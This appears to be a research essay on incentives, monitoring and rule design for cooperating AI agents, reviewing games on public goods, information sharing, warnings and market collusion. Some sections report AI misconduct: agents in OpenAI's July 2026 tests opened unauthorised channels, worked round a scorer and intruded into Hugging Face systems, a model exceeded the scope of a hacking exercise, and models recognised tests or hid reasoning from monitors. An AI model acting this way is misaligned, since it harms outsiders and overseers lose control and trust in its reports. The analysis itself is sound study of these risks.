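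Maskin showed that when agents are self-interested, a planner who accepts an outcome under one set of preferences must also accept it under any other set in which it has not fallen in anyone's ranking. If agents may have any preferences at all, a planner who wants exactly one outcome for each set of preferences must therefore choose the same outcome for all of them.

Dutta and Sen show that with three or more agents, one partially honest agent is enough to remove this limit, even if the planner doesn't know which agent it is. The result still requires a mild condition called no veto power, which means the planner must accept any outcome that all agents but one rank first.

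In their procedure, each agent reports everyone's preferences, which all the agents know, and names an outcome and a whole number. If all agents, or all but one, report the same preferences and name the same outcome, and that outcome is acceptable for those preferences, the planner carries it out. Otherwise, the agent who named the highest number chooses the outcome.

Suppose everyone tells the same lie. No agent can change the outcome alone, so self-interested agents have no reason to stop lying, and the lie is an equilibrium. If one agent is partially honest, the lie is no longer an equilibrium, because that agent prefers to tell the truth when doing so does not change the outcome. The outcome is still wrong at this point, since the others outnumber the honest agent. But once the reports differ, any of the others can break the remaining agreement, name the highest number and choose the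 outcome. The situation is stable only if all agents but one already have their favourite outcome, and the planner accepts that outcome anyway.

Economists have criticised procedures that use numbers in this way, because an agent that wants to win can always name a higher one and so has no best choice. Dutta and Sen avoid this problem if all agents are partially honest and the planner can withhold goods from some of them without affecting the rest, as in an economy where people trade. Each agent reports the preferences. If one agent disagrees with the rest, it gets what it would have got by agreeing and the others get nothing. If disagreement is wider, everyone gets nothing. No agent can change its own share by changing its report, so each does best to tell the truth, whatever the others do.

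With only two agents, honesty helps less. If their reports conflict, the planner cannot tell who lied, and some goals remain out of reach even if both agents are partially honest. One such goal is to accept every outcome that the two could not both improve on. Other goals become possible, such as letting each agent strike out a set number of its least preferred outcomes and accepting any remaining outcome that the two could not both improve on.

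The result also depends on what agents are honest about. Lombardi and Yoshihara consider agents that care about reporting some people's preferences truthfully but not others'. Maskin's limit again applies in full if, for each agent, at least one other agent does not mind misreporting that agent's preferences, and if each agent's preferences can vary independently of everyone else's. An AI agent that describes its own goals accurately but is careless about other agents' goals would be little help to a planner.

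Partial honesty would not make the agent that skipped its checks admit it if admitting it brought a fine, but it could make a witness useful. Suppose a third agent sees whether the first one checked its work and gains nothing from either answer. If the witness is partially honest, it reports what it saw, and a fine of more than 1 then gives even a knave a reason to check. If the witness receives part of the fine, or works for the same operator as the agent it is reporting on, it has a reason to lie, and its slight preference for truth will not stop it.

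## How cooperative AI agents are

Witnesses that slightly prefer telling the truth, or teammates that check their work unasked, help a rule-maker only if such agents exist. Huang and colleagues estimated *λ* to be near zero for four of five models, which suggests that such agents are rare, yet the same four models mostly kept agreements that nobody enforced. Other researchers have varied how much an agent gives up by helping.

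### Contributing with and without sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game modelled on a 2006 experiment with people. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot. The pot grew by 60 percent and the members split it equally. In one group, members could also use a separate allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. Members of the other group could not reward or punish. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation. The prompt explained the rules without telling the agents what to aim for.

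If all seven agents join one group, a contributed token returns 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gives it. The agent therefore loses more on each token it gives than in Fehr and Gächter's game, where the return was 0.4. Counting the unspent allowance, each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone gives everything and 40 if nobody gives anything.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riders (%) | Tokens earned per round |
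|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 39.8 |

A free-rider here is an agent that gives five tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models gave less than the others, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not lead to cooperation.

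The evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation is weaker. The two kinds of model differ in many ways besides reasoning, and in o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, contributions rose with effort. But the high-effort figures come from a single run, which also had more free-riders. Agents in that run earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had given anything. Rewards only move tokens between members, so punishment must account for the loss.

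The agents' explanations do not distinguish knights from knaves either. A Llama agent that gave all 20 tokens reasoned that this would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In this game, giving lowers an agent's payoff unless other members reward it enough, which the agent also hoped they would do. A knave who got the arithmetic wrong would contribute for the same reason. An o1-mini agent reasoned correctly that in a group without sanctions it would earn most by giving nothing. Since the prompt set no goal, it may have taken its own payoff as the score to maximise.

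### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of one model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. For 20 rounds, agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, so it neither gains nor loses by helping. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits immediately finishes about 204 tasks.

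In the notation used earlier, any *w* above zero is enough to make an agent help here. Even a knave has no reason to refuse, so it should help when instructed to. An agent that withholds information therefore can't play well, isn't paying attention, or wants to do better than the others.

To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent out all the requests, so the agents had only to answer them and submit tasks. In another, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents had only to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of what the simple program achieved:

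| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 played almost perfectly when software did the answering but very badly when it had to answer others, so it understood the game but failed to pass on information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at asking. Yadav and colleagues analysed 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting, and concluded that the weak performers were withholding information by choice. A model's general ability, measured by its rating on a public leaderboard, did not predict how well it did in the game.

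The results for o3-mini do not fit this account well. When its agents wrote their own requests, they answered 95 percent of them and reached half the possible output. When software wrote the requests, output fell to 17 percent. If the agents were consistently unwilling to help, that would have shown in both versions. The software asks every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, so the agents probably faced far more requests than they would have sent one another, and may have handled them differently. If so, the test measures o3-mini's behavior under that load as much as its willingness to help.

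Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues suggest why more capable models need not be more cooperative. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), they argue that developers train and test models mostly on things that do not react, such as fixed texts and benchmarks. A model trained this way gets little practice with others who change their behaviour in response to it. The argument fits the public goods game, where free-riding now affects what the others do later. It explains less in Yadav and colleagues' game, where an agent can do its part without predicting what others will do.

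### Paying to warn a teammate

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied effort that one agent makes at its own expense and that helps another. Two agents each have a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, an agent must give up a reward of 0.35 for answering a small question of its own and also pay a fee. It can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds only if both agents end up choosing the best safe option.

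In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeds if the tested agent pays for the information and fails if it does not. Success is worth 1 in total, of which the tested agent gets a set share. With a fee of 0.10, helping costs the agent 0.45, so it profits only if its share is above 45 percent. If its share is 25 percent, it loses 0.20 by helping, while its partner gains at least 0.75. An agent with a *w* of about 0.27 or more would still help.

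Malenfant put 3,015 such choices to each of five models, which almost always understood which option gave them more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would lose it 0.05 and always helped when it would gain 0.05. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of the choices in which it stood to lose, and sometimes explained that it put the partner's safety first. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 percent of those choices, but in 14.8 percent of the ones where it would lose only 0.05. No fixed *w* produces this pattern, because an agent with a fixed weight on its partner's welfare would help most often when it had the least to lose.

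Sol may have been obedient rather than selfish. Malenfant treats the private payoff as the objective assigned to the agent. On that reading, Sol did what it was asked and Fable departed from its assignment to benefit its partner, and an employer might want either behavior.

When Malenfant let both agents act freely, the models' ranking reversed, so relying on the scripted version alone would have put the wrong model in charge of warnings. Fees between 0.15 and 0.30 create a social dilemma, because the pair does better if both help than if neither does, but each agent does better by letting the other pay. Sol still helped in 98.9 percent of cases at a fee of 0.15 and in 70 percent at 0.30. Fable helped in 55.6 percent of cases with no fee and in 5.6 percent at 0.15. Its teams never succeeded, even with no fee, so Fable may also have mishandled the procedure.

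Success does not prove cooperation either. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the prompts of Muse Spark 1.1, another of the five models, to raise its score. Its teams' success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 percent of games, while the share of agents paying for information fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The new prompt relied on the fact that the most attractive option in the game was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant made a different option unsafe, success fell to 12.5 percent in one variant and to zero in another.

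### The agents that joined forces in July 2026

In all three games, agents could not hurt anyone outside the group. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests also worked for one another, and their cooperation harmed outsiders.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well its models could break into software when they had fewer safeguards than its public products. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were from the unsolved 198.

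The agents offered one another expertise in return for help. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group. Many already had the answers but believed that the automatic scorer would reject them because of how the agents had found them. Their search for a way around the scorer led to the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had found the answers.

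OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages came from ordinary training in teamwork. It trains some agents to share work through a proper channel, and it found rare cases during training in which agents without that channel made their own. If this is right, the agents kept cooperating as they had been trained to, even where the rules forbade it.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that 533 agents were active on the message board at the height of the intrusion, and that over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the intrusion was out of bounds and unethical, but they joined because they expected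 the results to be useful to everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. A knight, as defined here, behaves this way. But the sacrifice may have been small. The agents recruiting volunteers looked for others with little budget left, and told at least one that its attempt could no longer score anything. An agent that believes this expects to lose almost nothing by volunteering, so a very small *w* is enough to make it agree.

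Some other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent paused because it thought the next step would do unauthorised harm, then carried on when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

### Peers and the public

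Törnberg distinguishes what a population of agents can achieve together from whether it serves the purposes people set for it. The same distinction applies to a single agent's motives. An agent can be cooperative towards its peers (the other agents it works with) without being loyal to the public (everyone else its actions affect).

One weight *w* cannot describe such an agent. Suppose that it gives peers a weight of *w*<sub>p</sub> and the public a weight of *w*<sub>q</sub>. For an act that brings the agent a private return *v*, its peers a benefit *p* and the public a benefit *q*, the total is

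*v* + *w*<sub>p</sub> × *p* + *w*<sub>q</sub> × *q*.

A shortcut might bring an agent nothing, raise its peers' payoff by 10 and lower the public's by 30. A knave would have no reason to take it. An agent that gives its peers' payoff a weight *w*<sub>p</sub> of 0.2 and the public's a weight *w*<sub>q</sub> of 0.1 gets a total of 2 − 3 = −1 and refuses. If training raises *w*<sub>p</sub> to 0.5 and leaves *w*<sub>q</sub> unchanged, the total becomes 5 − 3 = 2, and the agent takes the shortcut.

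Guzman Piedrahita, Yadav, Malenfant and their colleagues measured only *w*<sub>p</sub>, because their games have no public. A model that does well in them might be a good team member and a bad public servant. Hume thought this happened to honest men when they acted for a party. Huang and colleagues' proposal to train agents to value total welfare is ambiguous in the same way, because their *W* adds up the payoffs of everyone in the game, and whoever writes the training scenarios decides who that includes.

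The July incident does not show how low the agents' *w*<sub>q</sub> was, because their own test scores were also at stake and so part of their motive was private. The agent that resumed because a peer said it could may have cared about outsiders but been wrong about who could give permission. Changing its motives would not correct that mistake, and clearer lines of authority would not restrain an agent that knowingly acts without permission.

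### Estimating the share of knaves

A rule-maker deciding how much checking to do would like to know what share of its agents are knaves. The July incident gives different answers depending on which agents are counted. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board, or 58 percent, took part in the intrusion. Of those active at its height, more than 90 percent did. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the participants were at most a few percent of the total. Most of the others never joined the board and so never faced the same temptation.

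The share also depends on the instructions and software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily its models compromise infrastructure and found that they can be more than a hundred times less prone to do so with the system prompt and software used in ChatGPT. A share measured under bare test conditions could therefore be far too high for the finished product, and one measured in the product could be far too low for an operator who strips out the instructions. Results also go out of date. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games in early 2025, on models that developers have since replaced several times.

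Cooperativeness is harder to sample in AI agents than in people, because 1,000 runs of one model sample only one character, whereas a poll of 1,000 people samples 1,000. More runs make the estimate for that model more precise but provide no information about its next version. Mixing models from different developers helps less than it seems to because, as Törnberg points out, nominally independent agents may share training data and systematic errors.

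Copies of the same model do not always act alike, however. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the model's cyber safeguards disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 percent, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 11 and 35 percent. In the other 34 runs, the model stayed within the exercise.

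If each copy misbehaves independently with a probability of 21 percent, knaves will practically never hold a majority among 101 copies, so a majority vote would be safe. But at least one of ten copies would misbehave about 90 percent of the time, which matters if a single copy can do the damage. In the earlier calculation, the 101 copies were instead either all knaves or all honest. Which case applies depends partly on whether the copies can talk to each other. Separate runs can go different ways, but on the July message board, nearly everyone active at the height of the intrusion ended up on the same side.

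Models also often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in the institute's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The same report describes an OpenAI test in which agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once told that a monitor was watching.

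A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's audits look for internal signs that the suspicion shaped one of the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the audits found such signs in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

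An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for signs of deception, warns that a system able to deceive and to recognise a test could look harmless in evaluation and act differently in use. Tests would then understate the share of knaves. But an agent that thinks the people it is dealing with are simulated may behave worse than it would towards real ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the hacking exercise and found that Mythos 5 often gave this belief as its reason for attacking, without good grounds.

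They also found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Its belief that nothing was real may therefore have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good conduct deserves less credit when the model suspects a simulation, because a knave would behave well then too.

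One remedy is a test that models cannot recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a way to produce scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from records of real use. The scenarios vary in such things as whether the model faces replacement and how much freedom it has. The method has been shown to work only on the models tested so far, and the paper lists the narrow range of scenarios and the models' awareness of evaluation among its limitations.

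## Whether AI agents respond to payments, penalties and monitoring

A rule-maker who cannot estimate the share of knaves can still adopt a knaves strategy, but it works only on agents that change their behaviour when their interests change. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether AI agents do this.

### Agents that can fine one another

People in public goods games contribute much more once they can punish each other. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. Teo gave the same option to groups of four agents built on Qwen 2.5. After each round, an agent saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten penalty points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. A player gains 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it, so one point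 for every five tokens kept cancels the gain.

The agents contributed less with punishment than without it at all six model sizes that Teo tested. In the last round, the difference ranged from 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

Poor targeting may explain part of the fall in contributions. At three of the six model sizes, agents that gave more were also punished more, and a knave facing such fines does best to give less. Poor targeting doesn't explain the result for the largest model, which tended to punish low contributors but still gave slightly less (7.5 tokens instead of 8.0). Teo warns that the targeting changed with the wording of the prompt, and that the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment.

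Another of Teo's tests suggests that these agents do not work out their incentives. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end than when it described ten rounds, as Nash's argument about repeated games predicts. But its contribution hardly changed when the prompt announced the final round, even though a knave has no future cooperation to protect at that point. Teo concludes that the models learn a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game during training and apply it instead of working through the rounds. The models were small by current standards, and Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models do defect in the last round.

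### Instructed knaves under four sets of rules

More capable models respond better. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, put six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba through four social dilemmas. They told every agent to maximise its own points, so the agents were knaves by instruction. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner nothing. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four sets of rules, each of which can make cooperation pay:

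- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round. Two players who cooperate until the other defects can expect 10 points each, while one who defects at the start can expect 7.
- With reputation, players meet a new partner each round and see a record of that partner's past play.
- With mediation, a program plays for anyone who delegates to it. If it cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does, no player ever loses by delegating.
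- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. If a defector must pay the other player more than 1 point, cooperating pays better whatever the other player does.

Under mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. In the results, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 the payoff when everybody cooperates:

| Rules | Equal mix of six models | After selection |
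|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less, as they might if users switched to the most successful agents. This selection drives out the few cooperative agents when there are no added rules, but with the rules it drives out agents that fail to cooperate even though cooperating would earn them more.

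This is good evidence that a knaves strategy can work on AI agents that have a clear goal. Without added rules, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the rules, most of them cooperated, and their written reasons were mostly about their own payoff.

Reputation depends heavily on agents understanding their incentives. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, so a good record did not help an agent. Reputation also worked better when the game was more likely to stop, although a shorter future gives a knave less reason to protect its record. A rule that would control perfect knaves may therefore fail with agents that pursue their own interest badly.

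Particular agents can also lose out when the average is good. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, which is possible only at other players' expense, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in this setting.

### Incentives that exist only in a prompt

A contract payment in CoopEval changes an agent's score. Operators often take the easier route of writing an incentive into the prompt, for example by saying that user satisfaction is the agent's main performance measure. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared the two approaches with six models in six settings where an agent could gain by misleading or exploiting others.

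In one setting, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. Overstating the value brought a larger share, but in some runs a false claim carried a penalty of 80 or 250 tokens. Since no lie could gain more than 100 tokens, the 250-token penalty made lying a certain loss, and the five reasoning models almost stopped doing it. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without reasoning training, barely changed its behavior.

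In four other settings, the incentive only restated or multiplied a goal the agent already had, and behaviour changed much less. On a scale where 0 means no reaction, Zaman and colleagues measured an average of 0.25 in the bargaining game and 0.18 in a committee where the agent's favoured candidate could win or lose, but only 0.01 to 0.08 in these four settings. They conclude that stating an incentive is not enough to bind an agent.

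The evidence in *Knights and Knaves* supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion. An agent that wants as many tokens as possible makes the same choice when every token counts double, so even a perfect knave would not respond to some of these incentives. Zaman and colleagues caution that the size of a reaction is not directly comparable between settings, yet their conclusion rests on such a comparison. The averages also hide differences between models. In one of the four settings, an agent sorted a user's email under a hidden instruction to bury messages on a certain topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 reacted clearly to a stated performance measure there, while the other four models hardly did.

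Offering agents something they say they want does no better. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94 percent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

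The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. When the prize would go to a harmful cause, judges preferred the text only 40.5 percent of the time. The quality of the models' writing therefore depended on what the prompt asked for, and to some extent on whether it would do harm, but not on their own rankings.

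Offering AI agents money has had mixed results. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found that a promise of payment had no detectable effect on accuracy. The test could easily have missed an effect, because the models solved four of the tasks at least 90 percent of the time without any promise, and may have lacked the ability to do better on others, such as counting the zeros in a grid.

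Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, measured effort and choice as well as success in five older models, including GPT-4o. The models rated how motivated they were to do each task, and they tended to choose the tasks they rated higher and to do them better (the correlation with overall performance was 0.33 to 0.41). This need not mean that motivation improves performance, because a model may simply give higher ratings to tasks it can do. The experiments with altered prompts are more informative. Promising a $1,000 reward or threatening punishment raised the ratings and made a model much more likely to pick that task, but had mixed effects on performance. Prompts that called the task pointless reliably lowered effort.

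If this holds for newer models, a stated payment might steer agents towards tasks they would otherwise avoid, as Cursor's agents avoided difficult ones, but it would be a poor way to get those tasks done carefully. The rewards in all three studies existed only in the text. No agent received anything it could use later, such as a larger computing budget, so the studies do not show how an agent would respond to a payment it could spend.

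### A governance graph for firms that collude

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching consequences to rules through a "governance graph". The graph maps the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the permitted moves between them. It is separate from the agents and depends only on their public behavior, so it can govern any model.

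Suppose the graph governs two AI agents that run rival firms, and the rules forbid them to divide the market. The operator first publishes a manifest, a file that states who must obey each rule, what the rule requires, when it applies and what happens if an agent breaks it. After each round of trading, a monitoring program called the Oracle reads the public record of quantities and prices. If the pattern looks like collusion, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest allows the proposed penalty, changes the firm's status from active to warned, and records the change in a log that nobody can alter. Before the next round, the firm receives a notice of its standing and how to restore it.

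If the evidence continues, the Controller fines the firm and eventually suspends it. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can earn credits by behaving well.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion paper that shares the title *Institutional AI*. They built on an earlier experiment in which two AI firms sold the same two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The firms could not talk to each other, but each came to dominate the market for the product it made more cheaply.

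In the earlier experiment, the price of a product was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. Each product cost one firm 40 a unit to make and the other 50, and each firm had the lower cost on one product. If both firms sell both products in ordinary competition, each earns about 1,444 a round and customers pay about 63 per unit. If each firm sells only its cheaper product, each earns 1,800 and customers pay 70. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more a round.

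To deter a knave, a penalty must satisfy

*p* × *S* ≥ Δ*π*,

where Δ*π* is the gain from colluding, *p* the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* what the penalty costs the firm. If the Oracle catches one case in four, the penalty here must cost at least 1,422, which is almost a whole round's profit under competition.

An agent responds to what it believes the probability *p* to be. In Huang and colleagues' test, Grok 4.1 Fast broke a contract far less often when its prompt said that somebody would enforce it. But agents may also respond to monitoring by becoming harder to monitor, which lowers the true *p*. In the OpenAI test, they wrote down less of their reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. The Oracle avoids this particular problem because it reads quantities and prices, which a firm cannot withhold.

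Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets with no rules against collusion, 90 in which each firm's prompt included a ban on it, and 90 under the governance graph. The firms were copies of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, or a pairing of two of these. The collusion scale ran from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

With no rules, the average collusion score was 3.1 and half the markets reached the severe level. Under the governance graph, the average fell to 1.8 and five of 90 markets (5.6 percent) were severe. The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The graph reduced collusion but did not end it, since an average of 1.8 is still close to the moderate level.

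Besides enforcing its rules, the graph sent firms a new notice every round with their standing and the penalties they faced, whereas the ban was a fixed text. Some of the improvement may come from these reminders. A fairer comparison would include firms that receive the same notices but are never fined.

Written bans sometimes work. In Zaman and colleagues' village game, in which agents contribute to a common pool, Grok 4 kept none of its tokens when its prompt prohibited manipulation and 96 percent of them when its prompt allowed it. A ban may work better in this game than in a market because an agent knows when it is keeping its tokens, while a firm that concentrates on the product it makes most cheaply may not recognise that it is dividing the market.

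### Changing payoffs and removing options

Pierucci and colleagues argue that the graph makes compliance the rational choice whatever an agent's dispositions. This is true of an agent that weighs the penalty against its gain, which Llama 3.3 70B did not do in the bargaining game. A fine on an agent's own score would also have little effect if the agent is willing to fail its own task to help others, as some agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests were.

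But the graph includes both fines and suspensions. A fine changes what an agent earns and leaves it free to act as before. A suspension removes some of its options, so it works even if the agent doesn't care about being suspended.

Fines alone never stop an agent that ignores all penalties and breaks a rule every round. If a monitor catches one breach in four and the first detection leads to permanent suspension, the agent breaks the rule four times on average. If the agent must first be warned and then fined, and neither step lapses, suspension takes three detections and the average rises to 12 breaches. If each detection instead leads to a three-round suspension, the agent breaks the rule in about four of every seven rounds. Starting with milder penalties gives a responsive agent time to correct itself, but it also lets an unresponsive one do more damage. Software that makes the breach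 impossible prevents that damage entirely.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared several checks of both kinds in one simulated market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. In any trade, an agent could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Every prompt said that the agent had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise its own total. The market ran for 200 rounds, and from round 51 Ng and Shen added programmed cheats. Honest agents' total gains were:

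| Rules added to free communication | Total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out the trade | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop trading partners | 1,352 |
| Governance graph | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 |
| Punishing others at one's own expense | 685 |

The mediator ranked first. It prevents cheating rather than penalising it, because when both sides delegate a trade, neither can withhold the goods. Contracts let agents break their word and pay a penalty, and agents broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due. Ng and Shen ran each market only once and with one model, so small differences between rows mean little. But the low score for punishment fits Teo's result, and Ng and Shen attribute it to agents leaving the expense of punishing to others.

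Contracts did better than mediation in CoopEval but worse in Ng and Shen's market. In CoopEval, the agreed payments happened automatically. Ng and Shen's agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange, and they traded less than a quarter as often as agents with no added rules.

A mediator also removes an option only from agents that choose to delegate to it. In CoopEval, GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when delegating was better, and GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation. A rule-maker who expects agents to miss or ignore their incentives would have to make the mediator compulsory.

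| Check | What it needs from the agent | If the agent ignores incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, bonus or contract payment | It weighs the payment against its gain | Conduct stays the same, though a fine can compensate victims |
| Repetition or reputation | It considers later rounds | Conduct stays the same |
| Optional mediator | It sees that delegating pays | Works only if the agent happens to delegate |
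| Suspension after a breach | Nothing | Stops later breaches but not the first |
| Compulsory mediator or software block | Nothing | Works until the agent finds a way round it |

The last row matters for capable agents. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation in July 2026. Someone has to foresee such a route to close it, but a penalty can apply to any route the monitor detects.

Removing options also cannot make an agent careful. Software can reject code that fails a test, but it cannot make an agent look for faults that no test covers, which is the kind of hidden effort Huang and colleagues studied. If payments do not increase that effort either, the rule-maker has to rely on the agent's dispositions or its obedience. Obedience looks promising, since Zhou and Ackerman found that a plain request for effort improved most of the work. But an agent that works hard because its prompt asks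 it to is not acting out of self-interest, so an institution that depends on such requests no longer follows a knaves strategy.

### Would a check crowd out an AI agent's cooperation?

A weak check can make willing people cooperate less. None of the studies described here directly tests whether this also happens to AI agents. Most could not have detected it, because CoopEval and Ng and Shen both instructed their agents to be selfish, and such agents have little willingness to cooperate that a weak check could reduce.

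A few results are compatible with crowding out. Teo's agents contributed less when punishment was possible, and some of Huang and colleagues' agents did worse in the stag hunt under enforced contracts. But badly aimed fines could explain the first result, and badly written contracts the second. Teo also gave the same penalty four names, from "fee" to "punishment", and the harshest word did not consistently lower contributions, as it probably would have if the agents had been reacting to an implied insult.

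The human tendency to treat a moral decision as a calculation once a check is in place seems especially likely to carry over to language models, because they respond to the kind of text in front of them. A prompt that mentions fines reads more like an economics exercise than a prompt about a shared project does, and the expected answer in such exercises is often to defect. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test.

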